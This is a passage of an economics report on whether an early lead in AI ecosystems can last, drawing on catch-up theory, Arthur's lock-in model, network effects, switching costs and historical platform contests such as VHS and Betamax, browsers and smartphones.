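In 1988 Perez and the economist Luc Soete asked when a less advanced country has the best chance of catching up. The obvious answer is when a technology is old, because its machines and methods are standard and cheap labour counts for more. Perez and Soete argued that there is also an opening at the very beginning, and that it is the better one. Perez (2001), in *Technological change and opportunities for development as a moving target*, summarises how the opening for an independent challenger changes:

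| Phase of the technology | Opening for a challenger | What the challenger needs |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Broad | Knowledge, and the ability to imitate and innovate |
| Early growth | Narrow | Knowledge plus experience of production |
| Late growth | Very narrow | Experience, money and market power |
| Maturity | Widening | Low costs and the ability to copy |

In a technology's introductory phase, much of the necessary knowledge is public, often in universities. Investment costs are fairly low, and nobody has much experience yet. Established leaders may be at a disadvantage, because they have to abandon methods and equipment that served them well. A mature technology is easier to acquire, but profits are small, markets are stagnant and there is little room for improvement. It can give a country its first factories and skills, but not a way to catch up with the leaders.

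Entering early is much easier than surviving. Many companies from developing countries entered microelectronics and software at the start. Perez writes that many of these "bright early stars" disappeared during the growth phases, when the business needed more capital and constant innovation. South Korean memory chips and Singaporean hard drives were exceptions, and unusual local conditions helped each succeed. Early entrants also needed roads, power, trained people and demanding local customers.

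Later research is similarly cautious. Malerba and Lee (2021), in *An evolutionary perspective on economic catch-up by latecomers*, describe catching up as an uncertain process that nobody can plan in detail and that depends on both learning and windows of opportunity. *A dynamic multi-sector analysis of technological catch-up* reports that successful latecomers specialise in fields where such windows open more often. A field in which the best model changes every few months should therefore be good for latecomers, provided they can afford to compete in each new generation.

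### Where does AI belong?

Perez told Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a former IBM executive, that she sees AI as a continuation of the ICT revolution, not the start of a new one. In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez (2024) gives two main reasons. First, AI depends on the internet, powerful chips and computers, which all belong to the ICT revolution. Second, a technological revolution is a group of connected innovations, usually with a cheap new input and a new infrastructure, so no single technology can be one, however powerful.

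Perez compares AI to plastics, which appeared in the middle of the mass-production revolution that had begun with oil and the assembly line. Plastics changed nearly every industry and destroyed the economies of several countries that exported natural materials, but they did not start a new revolution. She accepts that AI may later help start a sixth revolution, perhaps together with biotechnology and new materials.

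Others see AI as the start of a new wave or revolution. Creative Strategies sets out a scenario in which AI starts a sixth wave and is now in its speculative installation period. China's president, Xi Jinping, has called AI the fourth industrial revolution, according to Stanford HAI. A 2025 feature in the IMF's magazine says AI may rival steam, electricity and computing. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that some scholars rank the agricultural and industrial revolutions above other periods of technological change. If AI belongs with those two, comparing it to electricity understates its importance.

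Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Perez treats electricity as one branch of the steel and heavy-engineering revolution, because electrical equipment and cables needed cheap steel, while David and Wright treat the dynamo as a general-purpose technology in its own right, more important than the other innovations around it. Scholars still classify electricity in both ways after more than a century, so they are unlikely to agree soon on how to classify AI.

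If AI has begun a new technological revolution, a crash probably lies ahead and latecomers have their best opening now. If AI is part of the revolution that started in the 1970s, today's giant technology companies are typical of its middle period, and they already own much of what a latecomer would need. Individual technologies go through phases within a revolution, so AI could be young even if computing is mature.

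Perez's theory is least helpful on dates. In March 2002 the economist W. Brian Arthur used it to argue that the golden age of the information revolution was still to come, according to the *In the Press* page of Carlota Perez's website. In 2024 Perez wrote that ICT had brought the world to the threshold of a golden age. In *Articles and Blogs*, she attributes the delay mainly to China and a global financial system detached from production. She may be right, but a period that can last half a century is little help in deciding whether the opportunity in AI will close by 2030.

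### How good is the analogy?

There are very few cases. Ding uses three and Perez five, and they divide the same history differently. Researchers also chose the cases after the fact, from technologies that turned out to be important. One scholarly list of general-purpose technologies includes the waterwheel, railways, lasers and the factory system, and David and Wright remark that history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions. Each case does contain many observations. Factory electrification, for example, provides data on 14 groups of American industries and comparisons with Britain and Japan. Such data is useful evidence about how diffusion works, but it cannot show how often the early leader wins.

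AI has also reached people much faster than electricity did. In January 2022 Ding told Stanford HAI that AI was still in its "early innings". If it followed earlier technologies, he said, its effect on national productivity might take four decades from the advances of the 2010s to appear. He cited a 2018 survey in which only 3 percent of American firms were adopting AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT ten months after the interview, and anyone with a phone or a computer could use it at once, whereas electricity had first required power stations and house wiring.

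O'Reilly, who defends the diffusion theory, replies that the slow part is working out how to reorganise a company's work around the newest model, not getting access to it. That knowledge builds up person by person, and employees may even hide what they learn, because someone who shares a way to automate half of her job may be putting it at risk. O'Reilly's company sells AI training to businesses, so it has an interest in this view, but the history of the factories supports it, since owners could buy motors for decades before they redesigned their buildings.

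The causes David and Wright identified can help estimate how much of the old delay still applies. Expensive, scarce power held factories back for years, while AI users have had much less trouble getting access. Existing equipment and habits are still an obstacle, but AI might shorten this part of the delay too, because it can help plan its own use, which electric motors could not do. The delay therefore seems likely to be well under 40 years, although the history gives no basis for an exact figure.

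The most serious objection to the analogy is that AI helps to invent its successors, by writing code and running experiments, in a way that steam engines and motors did not. Defenders can reply that general-purpose technologies have always made research more productive in the industries that used them, and that engineers have long used computers to design better chips. The difference may be one of degree, but it could matter a great deal to followers. Britain caught up in electrification by copying a technology that was already well developed. Catching up this way is harder if the leader's technology keeps improving faster than others can copy it.

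David and Wright were wary of forecasting from history. They found that computers had spread roughly as far by the late 1980s as factory electrification had at the beginning of the 20th century. They concluded that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but warned that a productivity boom would not necessarily follow. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David likewise describes the move from one technology to the next as "contingent" and "path-dependent", meaning that it depends on particular events and earlier choices.

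The industrial cases are also weak evidence about ecosystems. In the early 1890s a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, wanted to bring in power from a nearby river, and Westinghouse and the German firm Siemens-Halske each proposed an electrical system. The mill had little reason to care whose motors other mills used, whereas a developer choosing a platform today usually does care what others have chosen, because platforms tend to have network effects.

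## What makes an ecosystem advantage last, and what makes it fade?

When people care what others have chosen, a small early lead can grow until hardly anyone wants the alternative. The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the best-known account of how this happens, first in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and then in the standard version, published in 1989.

### Arthur's model

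Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an older one. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks one technology and keeps it. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology also becomes more valuable with every adopter, either because of a network effect or because its makers learn from experience. A newcomer adds this value to their own preference and picks the technology with the higher total.

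In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a newcomer values her favourite technology at a and the other at b, and each past adopter of a technology adds r to its value. She will therefore abandon her favourite once the other leads by more than (a − b)/r adopters.

Suppose that people who prefer A value it at 10 and B at 8, that people who prefer B have the reverse values, and that each past adopter adds 0.1 to the value of the option they chose. People then follow their own tastes until one option leads by more than (10 − 8)/0.1, or 20 adopters. Until then, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead over B by one. One option eventually gets more than 20 ahead, on average after a little over 400 arrivals. From then on everyone chooses the leader, so its lead keeps growing.

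Someone who knew everybody's preferences could predict that one technology would take over, but not which one, because that depends on the order in which people happen to choose. Early adopters therefore influence the outcome far more than later ones, and the winner may not be the technology that would have served people best.

Arthur also warned governments that a small subsidy will not bring back a technology that has lost, while a large one will drive out the winner. Suppose A leads by 200. The lead is worth 20 points, so even people who naturally prefer B find A better by 18. A subsidy of 5 points for B changes nothing. A subsidy of 19 wins back B's natural supporters, and one of 23 wins everybody. Only a narrow range of subsidies would keep both technologies in the market.

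### What reopens the contest

If each past adopter adds only 0.02, the threshold rises from 20 to 100. Lock-in then takes about 10,000 arrivals instead of 400, because a random walk takes roughly 25 times as long to get five times as far.

The figure might be this low because people care little about what others use, or because of a converter, which is a device or program that makes one product work with another's complements or users. If a converter gives users of each technology 80 percent of the benefit of the other's adopters, a lead is worth only the remaining 20 percent, or 0.02 per adopter, and with a perfect converter it would be worth nothing.

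Now return to a value of 0.1 per adopter and suppose that B's makers improve it by 5 points for everyone. The improvement offsets a lead of 50 adopters, so both thresholds move by 50 in B's favour:

| Case | Everyone chooses B | The market splits | Everyone chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adopter adds 0.1 | B leads by more than 20 | Neither leads by more than 20 | A leads by more than 20 |
| Each adopter adds 0.02 | B leads by more than 100 | Neither leads by more than 100 | A leads by more than 100 |
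| Each adopter adds 0.1 and B improves by 5 | A leads by less than 30, or B leads | A leads by 30 to 70 | A leads by more than 70 |

If A was 25 adopters ahead, it had already locked in the market, but after the improvement it loses every new customer. If it was 50 ahead, the contest restarts as though neither had a lead. If it was 100 ahead, the improvement makes no difference.

A challenger also has to be quick. Once A is 1,000 adopters ahead, even B's natural supporters will choose B only if it is worth more than 108 to them, whereas 10 was enough at the start. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of this field, cites a rule of thumb from Andy Grove, Intel's former chief executive, that an incompatible improvement must be "ten times better".

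Fast technical progress therefore gives challengers a chance to win, but only if they make a good share of the advances. If A improves by 5 points as well, the thresholds return to where they were. Challengers might also keep falling further behind if a lead in capability helps the leader extend it, a possibility that researchers at RAND have modelled. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) applies Arthur's argument to large language models and concludes that rapid progress prevents stable dominance. In Arthur's model, this is true only while rivals' improvements outpace the growth of the leader's installed base, so it may stop being true of AI as adoption spreads.

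In this simplified model, existing users never switch, nobody sets prices, and newcomers do not think about the future. Farrell and Klemperer argue that foresight can make an early lead even more powerful, because people avoid a small network that they expect to stay small. Foresight can also help a challenger that everyone expects to win.

The model also assumes that the benefit of past adoption grows without limit. If that benefit stopped growing at 1.5 points, no lead could outweigh the 2-point gap between each person's favourite and the alternative, and both technologies would survive. So whether an ecosystem advantage lasts depends on where it comes from and how soon its benefits stop growing.

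### Network effects

*Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) distinguishes between direct and indirect network effects. A messaging app has a direct effect because its users benefit from each other's presence. An operating system has an indirect effect because having many users attracts more complements, such as apps, which then attract more users.

A direct network effect protects a leader only if its users find it hard to move together. *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (Hagiu, 2024) illustrates this with Craigslist, the American classified-ads site, and Zoom. Craigslist has no ratings and does not require an account, so any one user can leave freely. But its buyers and sellers are strangers with no easy way to agree on another site. In 2021 it took in about $660 million with only 50 employees. People who meet on Zoom mostly know each other, so they can switch together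 when one of them sends the rest a link to a different service.

Indirect network effects stop protecting the leader when the makers of complementary products serve its rival too. An app that runs equally well on two systems gives neither an advantage. The leader is safer if developers have to rewrite their software to move it to a rival's system, as with code written for Nvidia's CUDA.

Expectations matter for both kinds. Klemperer describes a firm that everyone believes could win back the market with a better product if it ever lost customers. People therefore keep choosing the firm, and it may never have to make the better product. Such a position can look solid and still collapse quickly if users begin to expect another firm to win.

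### Switching costs and habit

A switching cost keeps existing customers from leaving but does not attract new ones. Firms often sell cheaply at first and charge more once customers are locked in. But if a firm with many locked-in customers has to charge everyone the same price, it has a reason to keep that price high, because it earns more from those customers than it would gain by winning new ones. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect. A newcomer can then undercut the leader and win the buyers who have no supplier yet, so large market shares tend to shrink and small ones to grow.

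Switching costs make it easy to enter a market on a small scale but hard to enter on a large one. They fail to protect the leader when the market is growing fast and a newcomer can survive by serving only new customers. They protect the leader well in a slow-growing industry where only large firms can cover their costs, because a challenger then has to take customers from its rivals.

Customers may also stay for reasons that only look like switching costs. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,354 people who searched the web on desktop computers, 96 percent of whom mainly used Google. When the researchers asked some Google users to choose a default search engine and guided them through any change, only 1.2 percent chose Microsoft's Bing. They offered other Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58 percent accepted.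 A third of those who switched, or nearly one in five of those who received the offer, stayed with Bing when they had to choose again without payment.

Another group received $10 to change their default to Bing for only two days, with no reminder to change back. Among those who accepted, 46 percent were still using Bing two months later. In the exit survey, 42 percent of those who stayed said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to, and 38 percent said they preferred Bing.

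Allcott and colleagues estimate that switching search engines was itself a negligible barrier. Google's lead was inflated because many users had never tried Bing and 34 percent paid no attention to the choice. In their model, removing these frictions would raise Bing's share from 11 to 24 percent. Google would still have a large majority, because most people prefer it. The participants came from an online survey panel and may be more willing than most people to change software for $10, but the experiment is good evidence that people can stay with a product without being locked in. An advantage that rests on habit fades when people have a reason to try the alternative, such as a free trial or a new default.

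### Learning from users' data

Many AI companies hope for a cycle in which more users produce more data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more users. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model this as price competition between an established firm and a newcomer. Each product's value is s + f(N), where s is its value before any learning and f(N) is the value the firm has added by learning from N periods of sales. The value added by learning eventually stops rising as N grows.

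The advantage a firm gets from user data depends on whether each customer's data improve the product for other customers or only for that customer. Google Maps uses data from all drivers to predict traffic, so each new driver makes it better for the others. When a product learns this way, a firm that wins customers in one period has a larger advantage in the next. A smart thermostat mostly learns the habits of one household, which creates a switching cost that grows with use but doesn't help attract other households.

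A firm with less data can still win if it has more to gain from learning. Suppose the established product is worth 10 and data can add up to 5, while the newcomer's product is worth 8 and data can add up to 10. With all the data they can use, the established product would be worth 15 and the newcomer's 18. It may therefore be worthwhile for the newcomer to sell at a loss until it catches up.

In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright explain why a lead in data is often weaker than it looks. Customers may not care much about what the data improves. People choose a television for its picture and screen size, not its recommendations. A smart thermostat quickly learns most of what it needs, which helps explain why Nest, the first company to make one, now has strong competitors. Data can also go out of date, or rivals can buy similar data. The advantage lasts longer when rare cases matter, as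 in driver-assistance systems, where the difference between 99 and 99.99 percent accuracy can cost lives.

In search, the benefits of more data diminish. Using Bing's internal records, Allcott and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of past queries improved results by about the same amount. They estimate that with all of Google's data, the share of Bing's results that users click on would rise only from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. They call this estimate more speculative than their experiment because it depends on strong assumptions.

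*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain in AI programming tools. The researchers trained a code-completion model on the corrections that developers at Tencent Cloud made to its suggestions, and the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent. The model also got better for users outside the company, and it kept improving as the researchers added data.

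The two findings are compatible, because a logarithmic curve never levels off completely either. Dong and colleagues compared a model that learns from its users with one that does not. For a lead to last, a company with many users would also have to stay well ahead of a smaller one that learns from its own users.

Like the thermostat, AI assistants that remember a person's projects and preferences learn from each user's own history. *The Memory Wars* (2025) argues that this memory will lock people in, though it does not measure the effect. Hagiu expects companies to find it significantly harder to switch providers when their customised language models improve as employees use them. In both cases, the lock-in should weaken if customers can take their history to a competitor.

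### Scale and scarce inputs

In Klepper's model of shakeouts, scale helps large firms pull ahead. But Farrell and Klemperer point out that economies of scale alone do not favour an incumbent. If all its customers could move to a better rival at once, the rival would immediately have the same scale. Scale protects a leader when customers move slowly or when the leader has already spent money that a newcomer would still have to risk, but not when a challenger can win enough business at once, for example from a government or a very large customer.

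Control of a scarce input can protect a leader even if its customers have no loyalty. Fosfuri and colleagues cite tests by Boulding and Christen, who found that pioneers in consumer and industrial goods gained a cost advantage by securing inputs before others did. But other factors, including imitation by rivals, raised pioneers' costs.

*Beyond Private or Public* identifies data, computing power and talent as the concentrated inputs for language models. Controlling an input stops being an advantage when rivals can buy it or find a substitute. Talent is hard to keep because skilled people can change employers, while access to computing power depends partly on what governments allow companies to sell.

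### How rivals get round an ecosystem

Multi-homing weakens a leader because customers can try a rival's product without giving up the benefits of the leader's. The rival's product then only has to be worth its own cost, so the leader's advantage matters much less. Exclusive contracts prevent multi-homing, which is why the economist Carl Shapiro, whom Farrell and Klemperer cite, considers them especially threatening to competition in markets with network effects.

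Converters and open standards let a small product share in the benefits of a large network. Leaders often resist them. Gillette, in Klemperer's example, repeatedly changed its razors so that other companies' blades would not fit. An open technology also has no owner who will sell at a loss to win the first users. Open standards tend to be slow as well, because many standards bodies need near-unanimous agreement. In the body that develops internet standards, agreement took longer when participants had more patents or commercial interests at stake. Open standards therefore have the best chance if the industry agrees on them before any company has much to lose.

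Competitors can most easily copy features that everyone can see. If a software company learns from user data that people want a different menu, competitors can copy the menu without the data. Hagiu and Wright contrast this with a call centre that learns which employees should take the difficult calls. Its rivals can't see how it assigns calls, so they can't copy it.

The most drastic threat is a new architecture that makes old complements worthless. Speech-recognition programs such as Dragon once had to learn each user's voice, and they became more accurate with use, so users had more to lose by switching the longer they stayed. Over about a decade, developers learned to train systems on large databases of speech, and the new systems could understand almost anyone from the start. The hours users had spent training the old software no longer gave them a reason to stay. In Arthur's model, a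 change like this resets the number of past adopters to zero, however large the lead was.

More challengers do not always put the leader in more danger. If the people who leave scatter among several incompatible challengers, none may become large enough to replace the leader. A single large customer that chooses one challenger can do more damage, because it gives others a reason to follow.

### Conditions for a lasting advantage

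An ecosystem advantage should last where all six conditions below hold. If leaders that meet them all still lose their positions within a few years, the theory is wrong. Each condition comes with evidence that would contradict it in a particular market, with rough figures where they help.

1. Customers value the ecosystem more than any improvement that a rival is likely to make. *Evidence against:* new customers regularly choose a slightly better product that has far fewer users.
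2. Most customers and makers of complements commit to one product. *Evidence against:* over half of large customers use at least two competing products, or the most popular complements work equally well with a rival's.
3. Leaving is expensive, and most of the demand comes from customers who already have a supplier. *Evidence against:* many customers move within months of a better release, or the number of customers is still doubling every year or two.
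4. Rivals cannot connect to the ecosystem through a converter or an open standard. *Evidence against:* large customers already use such a connection for everyday work.
5. Rivals cannot buy, copy or do without the data, scale or inputs that the leader relies on. *Evidence against:* a company with a tenth of the leader's users, or without the scarce input, matches its product.
6. Old complements still work with each new generation of the technology. *Evidence against:* customers have to rebuild their work for the new generation even if they stay with the leader, so they lose little more by choosing someone else.

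## What happened in earlier platform contests?

Discussions of platforms usually rely on a few famous winners, such as Microsoft and Apple. Writers chose those cases because of how they ended, so the cases cannot show how often an early lead lasts. Studies that also count the losers give a better estimate.

### How often early leads last

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories, from chewing gum to personal computers. Much of the earlier research had used databases that contained only surviving firms and relied on each firm to say whether it was a pioneer. In one of these databases, 52 percent of firms called themselves pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead searched articles and books for accounts written while each market was forming, which helped them find pioneers that had since disappeared.

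They defined the pioneer as the first firm to sell a product in its category and could identify it in 36 categories. Of these pioneers, 47 percent failed and only 11 percent still led their markets. Their average market share was 10 percent, compared with about 30 percent in the earlier research. In categories that began after the Second World War, the pioneer's lead lasted a median of five years.

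Firms that led during a market's early growth did much better. Only 8 percent of them failed, and 53 percent were still in the lead. On average they had entered 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in the postwar categories. The comparison somewhat overstates their advantage, since a firm that leads a growing market has already survived some risky years. But early leaders are the relevant group for the ecosystem claim, because Sacks and Krishnan want the United States to have the most users, whether or not it was first.

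Most of the 36 categories are ordinary consumer goods with weak or no network effects. Some of the leads also ended after the study. Golder and Tellis list Kodak as the leader in cameras and Polaroid in instant photography, but both companies later went bankrupt as photography became digital.

*The Future of Platforms* (Cusumano, Yoffie and Gawer, 2020) compared the 43 largest listed platform companies of 1995–2015 with 100 conventional companies in the same businesses. The platforms had similar sales with about half as many employees, and their operating margin was 21 percent, compared with 12 percent for the conventional companies. The paper also identified 209 direct competitors that had failed or disappeared as independent companies, mainly because they charged one side of the market the wrong price, subsidised users too heavily or entered too late.

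In the study's sample, 209 of 252 platforms, or 83 percent, failed. That rate may not hold for platforms in general, because the researchers started with the biggest successes and then looked for their failed rivals, which left out medium-sized survivors and probably many obscure failures. The study also counts online marketplaces as platforms. AI models are more like operating systems, so they may fail at a different rate.

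MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Business Ecosystems Rise (and Often Fall)* reports on 57 ecosystems in 11 sectors. About half never reached a 50 percent market share. Another quarter won most of their market and then lost at least half of that share within seven years. Another tenth had started to decline, and fewer than 15 percent have kept their position, so far for an average of 23 years. So only about three in ten of the ecosystems that won at least half of their market kept it. Almost half of the winners were later entrants that had overtaken a pioneer.

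These figures are rough, because fifteen percent of 57 ecosystems is only eight or nine. The two studies also measure success differently. Still, the figures give no sign that platform leaders are safer than the early leaders in the consumer goods Golder and Tellis studied, although the theory of network effects might lead one to expect them to be.

### VHS and Betamax

*Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) traces the contest over home videocassette recorders. In 1974 electronics companies were developing six incompatible designs, four of which had serious flaws. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975, and the much smaller Japan Victor Company (JVC) introduced VHS a year later. Both designs drew on an earlier Sony machine and were similar in cost and performance.

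Sony's Betamax took 58 percent of the market in 1975–77 but fell behind JVC's VHS in 1978. Demand was growing so fast that no single company could make and distribute enough recorders, so both Sony and JVC needed allies. JVC was better at recruiting them. Its parent company, Matsushita, had large factories and was willing to make recorders for other firms to sell under their own names. Akio Morita, then Sony's president, later said it had been a "mistake" not to work harder at building a group of allies.

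Films on tape, the main complement to video recorders, became important only in the 1980s. Rental shops preferred to stock the format that most customers owned. This hastened the end of Betamax, which might otherwise have survived as a second format.

Sales of Betamax recorders rose every year for six years after VHS took the lead, but their market share kept falling, and by 1984 VHS was outselling Betamax four to one. Rising sales in a fast-growing market are therefore poor evidence that a company's position is safe. According to a teaching case from NYU Stern, Sony began making VHS recorders itself in 1988, and JVC earned little from its victory because it had shared the technology so openly.

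In Arthur's model of increasing returns, a lead becomes irreversible once it is large enough. Park (2004), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, tested this idea with simulations of the American market for video recorders. Sony's countermoves interrupted VHS's advance only temporarily, but Park found no critical mass beyond which the outcome could not have changed. VHS led for about 25 years, until DVDs replaced it.

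### Personal computers

MITS, a small company in New Mexico, pioneered the personal computer in 1975. Digital Research's CP/M was the most widely used operating system for business in the late 1970s, and it ran on machines from many manufacturers. Apple had its own system and a valuable complement in VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet.

IBM entered the personal computer market in 1981. Its reputation attracted buyers, and the open design of its computer attracted outside developers, as MIT Sloan Management Review notes. But IBM got its operating system from Microsoft and let Microsoft license it to other manufacturers. Compaq and others soon made compatible machines, so customers could run programs written for IBM's computer without buying from IBM. IBM's design became the standard, but within about ten years Microsoft and Intel, which made the main chip, controlled how it developed.

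Apple's Macintosh, introduced in 1984, had a graphical interface that made it easier to use than an IBM-compatible computer. Microsoft responded with Windows, which had a similar interface and still ran users' old programs. Windows began to sell in large numbers in 1990 and still runs most desktop and laptop computers. A leader can evidently survive a competitor's better product if it copies the improvement before many customers have left.

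### Web browsers

Netscape released its browser in 1994 and soon had most of the market. Microsoft followed in 1995 with Internet Explorer, which it gave away and then built into Windows. Netscape had lost its lead by the end of the decade, and American courts later found that Microsoft had broken antitrust law to protect its Windows monopoly.

Internet Explorer's market share fell from 95 percent in 2004 to 5 percent in 2016, according to Eastwood, in *Digital platforms*. Microsoft first lost users to Firefox because it neglected features and security, and then updated the browser too rarely to keep up with Google's Chrome. Putting the browser on nearly every new computer had been enough to win the market, but Microsoft's continued control of Windows was not enough to keep it when the product was neglected.

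A browser's main complement is the web, which uses open standards. Switching was expensive for companies that had built internal websites that worked only in Internet Explorer, but most people could install Firefox in a few minutes and keep both browsers. Chrome has led for more than a decade, helped by Google's search page and Android phones, so a lead can last in an open market too.

### Smartphones

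Before 2007, most of the world's smartphones ran Symbian, the system Nokia used, while BlackBerry was popular with office workers in North America. BlackBerry had a direct network effect because its messaging service worked only between BlackBerry phones. It also had switching costs because many companies had installed special servers for its email. Both systems had apps from outside developers, but those developers had no easy way to reach all users.

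Apple released the iPhone in 2007, with a large touchscreen and a proper web browser, and opened its App Store a year later. Google gave Android to manufacturers for free, so Samsung and others could compete with Apple without writing their own operating systems. Like JVC, Google gained by recruiting companies that could make and distribute far more devices than it could.

Eastwood reports that Microsoft took three years after the iPhone's release to update its phone software, and that Apple and Google were clearly ahead by then. Developers saw little reason to write apps for a third system, even after Nokia adopted Microsoft's software. BlackBerry's market share collapsed, as Betamax's had, even while its subscribers rose from under 10 million in 2007 to nearly 80 million in 2012.

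Apple's iOS and Google's Android have shared the smartphone market since about 2011. App developers usually write for both, which helps explain why neither has driven out the other.

| Contest | Early leader | Main complements | What tipped the market | How long the later lead lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home video | Betamax | Films on tape | JVC's allies in manufacturing and distribution, then rental shops | VHS: about 25 years |
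| Personal computers | CP/M and Apple | Spreadsheets and other programs | IBM's reputation, then cheap compatible machines | Microsoft: since the 1980s |
| Web browsers | Netscape | Websites, open to every browser | Free distribution with Windows | Internet Explorer: a little over ten years |
| Smartphones | Symbian and BlackBerry | Apps | The touchscreen, app stores and free Android software | Apple and Google: since about 2011 |

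### The QWERTY dispute

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David used the standard keyboard as an example of lock-in to an inferior product. By his account, inventors arrived at the QWERTY layout in the early 1870s, partly to stop the moving parts of early typewriters from jamming. Better machines later solved that problem, but by then typists had learned QWERTY. Offices therefore bought QWERTY machines, which gave new typists a reason to learn it too.

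August Dvorak, an American education professor, patented a rival layout with a colleague in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments in which typists' extra speed on Dvorak's keyboard repaid the cost of retraining them within ten days of full-time work. If that is right, employers ignored a very good investment for decades.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, two American economists, criticized this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy's study had measured its groups of typists by different methods, and that Dvorak, who was serving in the Navy as an efficiency expert, had probably been involved in it. A government trial in 1956 found no such benefit. Its ten typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the Dvorak layout. They then improved more slowly than QWERTY typists who received further training. Dvorak's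 supporters have questioned that trial's neutrality too, but later studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite mostly found that his layout had an advantage of only a few percent.

Despite the criticism, David is still right that typists, employers and manufacturers reinforced each other's choices, and the layout has outlived the typewriter. But the Navy study is too weak to support his claim of a large loss. If Dvorak's layout is only slightly faster, most people are right not to retrain. QWERTY is therefore good evidence that a standard can last for 150 years, but poor evidence that markets get stuck with bad ones.

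The QWERTY layout also did little for Remington, the first company to sell it. Other typewriter makers could copy the layout, so Remington could not use it to keep its customers.

### When a new kind of device changes the market

Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein examined several decades of computing in *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry* (1999). They found that the leading platform in each part of the industry usually lasted a long time, and that successful challengers tended to start in a different part.

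IBM introduced its System/360 mainframes in 1964. The whole family could run the same programs, and customers invested so much in software and training that rival mainframe makers gained little ground. Digital Equipment sold smaller "minicomputers" to scientists and engineers, who had few IBM programs to abandon. Makers of personal computers began with hobbyists and small businesses. In these markets, the newcomers could build their own software and other complements without winning over IBM's customers.

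Around 1990, networks of small computers became able to do some of a mainframe's work, and the two markets began to compete. IBM lost about $16 billion between 1991 and 1993. It still leads in mainframes, but most computing has moved elsewhere. Similarly, Microsoft kept its lead in personal computers while much of the world's computer use moved to phones.

Symbian and BlackBerry were also leaders displaced by a new kind of device. Their phones competed with the iPhone for the same buyers, but the touchscreen and the app store made most of the old apps and design skills useless. VHS lost its lead to a new device as well.

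Betamax, Netscape and Internet Explorer lost within their own markets. When VHS overtook Betamax, most eventual buyers of video recorders had not yet chosen a format, and users of both browsers could switch without losing access to the web. Myspace is a harder case for the theory. It was the largest American social network until Facebook passed it in the late 2000s, and its members could not take their connections with them when they left. But many members knew each other offline, so groups of friends could move together.

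A leader with strong complements is thus most vulnerable when a new device makes those complements less useful. It has time to respond, but dominant firms often fail to dominate the next era despite a strong incentive to do so, according to *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012). The paper uses IBM and Microsoft to show how running an old and a new business together can create conflicts. IBM, for example, let its personal computer group work independently at first, then took closer control as the group's interests began to clash with those of the older divisions.

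Some leaders do adapt. Facebook bought Instagram and WhatsApp when networks designed for phones threatened its original service. In a study reported in MIT Sloan Management Review, every ecosystem lost ground to a growing competitor at some point, and the ones that lasted responded by redesigning their platforms.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like the early video and smartphone markets, AI combines fast technical change with rapid growth. Fosfuri and colleagues describe Suarez and Lanzolla's argument that these two conditions together tend to undermine early entrants. One test found no first-mover advantage in security software, another fast-changing industry. However, technologically strong hard-disk firms benefited from entering early, and early internet companies with patents were more likely to survive. The leading AI laboratories are technologically strong, so they probably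 have better chances than the average pioneer.

The closest precedent may be the contest over voice assistants. Apple introduced Siri in 2011 as a feature of the iPhone, while Amazon invited outside developers to write apps, called skills, for its Alexa assistant. The number of skills rose from about 5,000 in late 2016 to more than 90,000 in 2019. In a 2020 article on platforms, Cusumano and colleagues expected the winner to be a company with many users and a lively ecosystem of apps.

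OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 with no outside apps, and it had hundreds of millions of weekly users within three years. It could answer a wide range of requests without a separate skill for each. Amazon rebuilt Alexa around large language models in 2025. Alexa's skills had given it little protection against a better general-purpose product, although Amazon still had millions of speakers in people's homes.

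AI differs from the earlier contests in ways that affect how long a lead might last. A tape fits only one kind of recorder, but people can instruct any AI model in ordinary language, so a rival is easier to try. Business software built around one model may be harder to move to another.

Costs also differ. Cusumano told Eastwood that writing an operating system costs the same whether the company sells it once or a million times, while Uber has to provide the service again for every ride. AI companies are somewhere in between. Training a model is a large fixed cost, but every answer also uses chips and electricity. Giving the product away, as Microsoft did with Internet Explorer, therefore becomes more expensive as people use it more.

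Unlike in AI, no government in the four contests stopped a leading company from selling a key component to a rival country. AI models also now help design their successors, which video recorders and browsers did not do. Challengers in all four contests had time to match or pass the leader's product, but challengers in AI may not have that time.

About 80 percent of the winning ecosystems in the study of 57 had more than half of their market within five years. If chatbots follow that rough timetable, a dominant one will probably be visible by late 2027, well before Sacks's date of about 2030. But agents may be a new kind of product with different complements, such as access to a company's files and software. A lead in chatbots might then be little help in winning over companies that delegate work to AI.

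## Can users and developers still switch between AI models?

A company that leads in chatbots or agents can keep its lead because its products stay better than its rivals' or because its customers find it hard to leave. The most detailed evidence on switching comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of AI models through a single connection and can change models by editing one line of code. OpenRouter publishes the number of tokens each model processes, so researchers can see how demand shifts between models.

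### How buyers respond to new models

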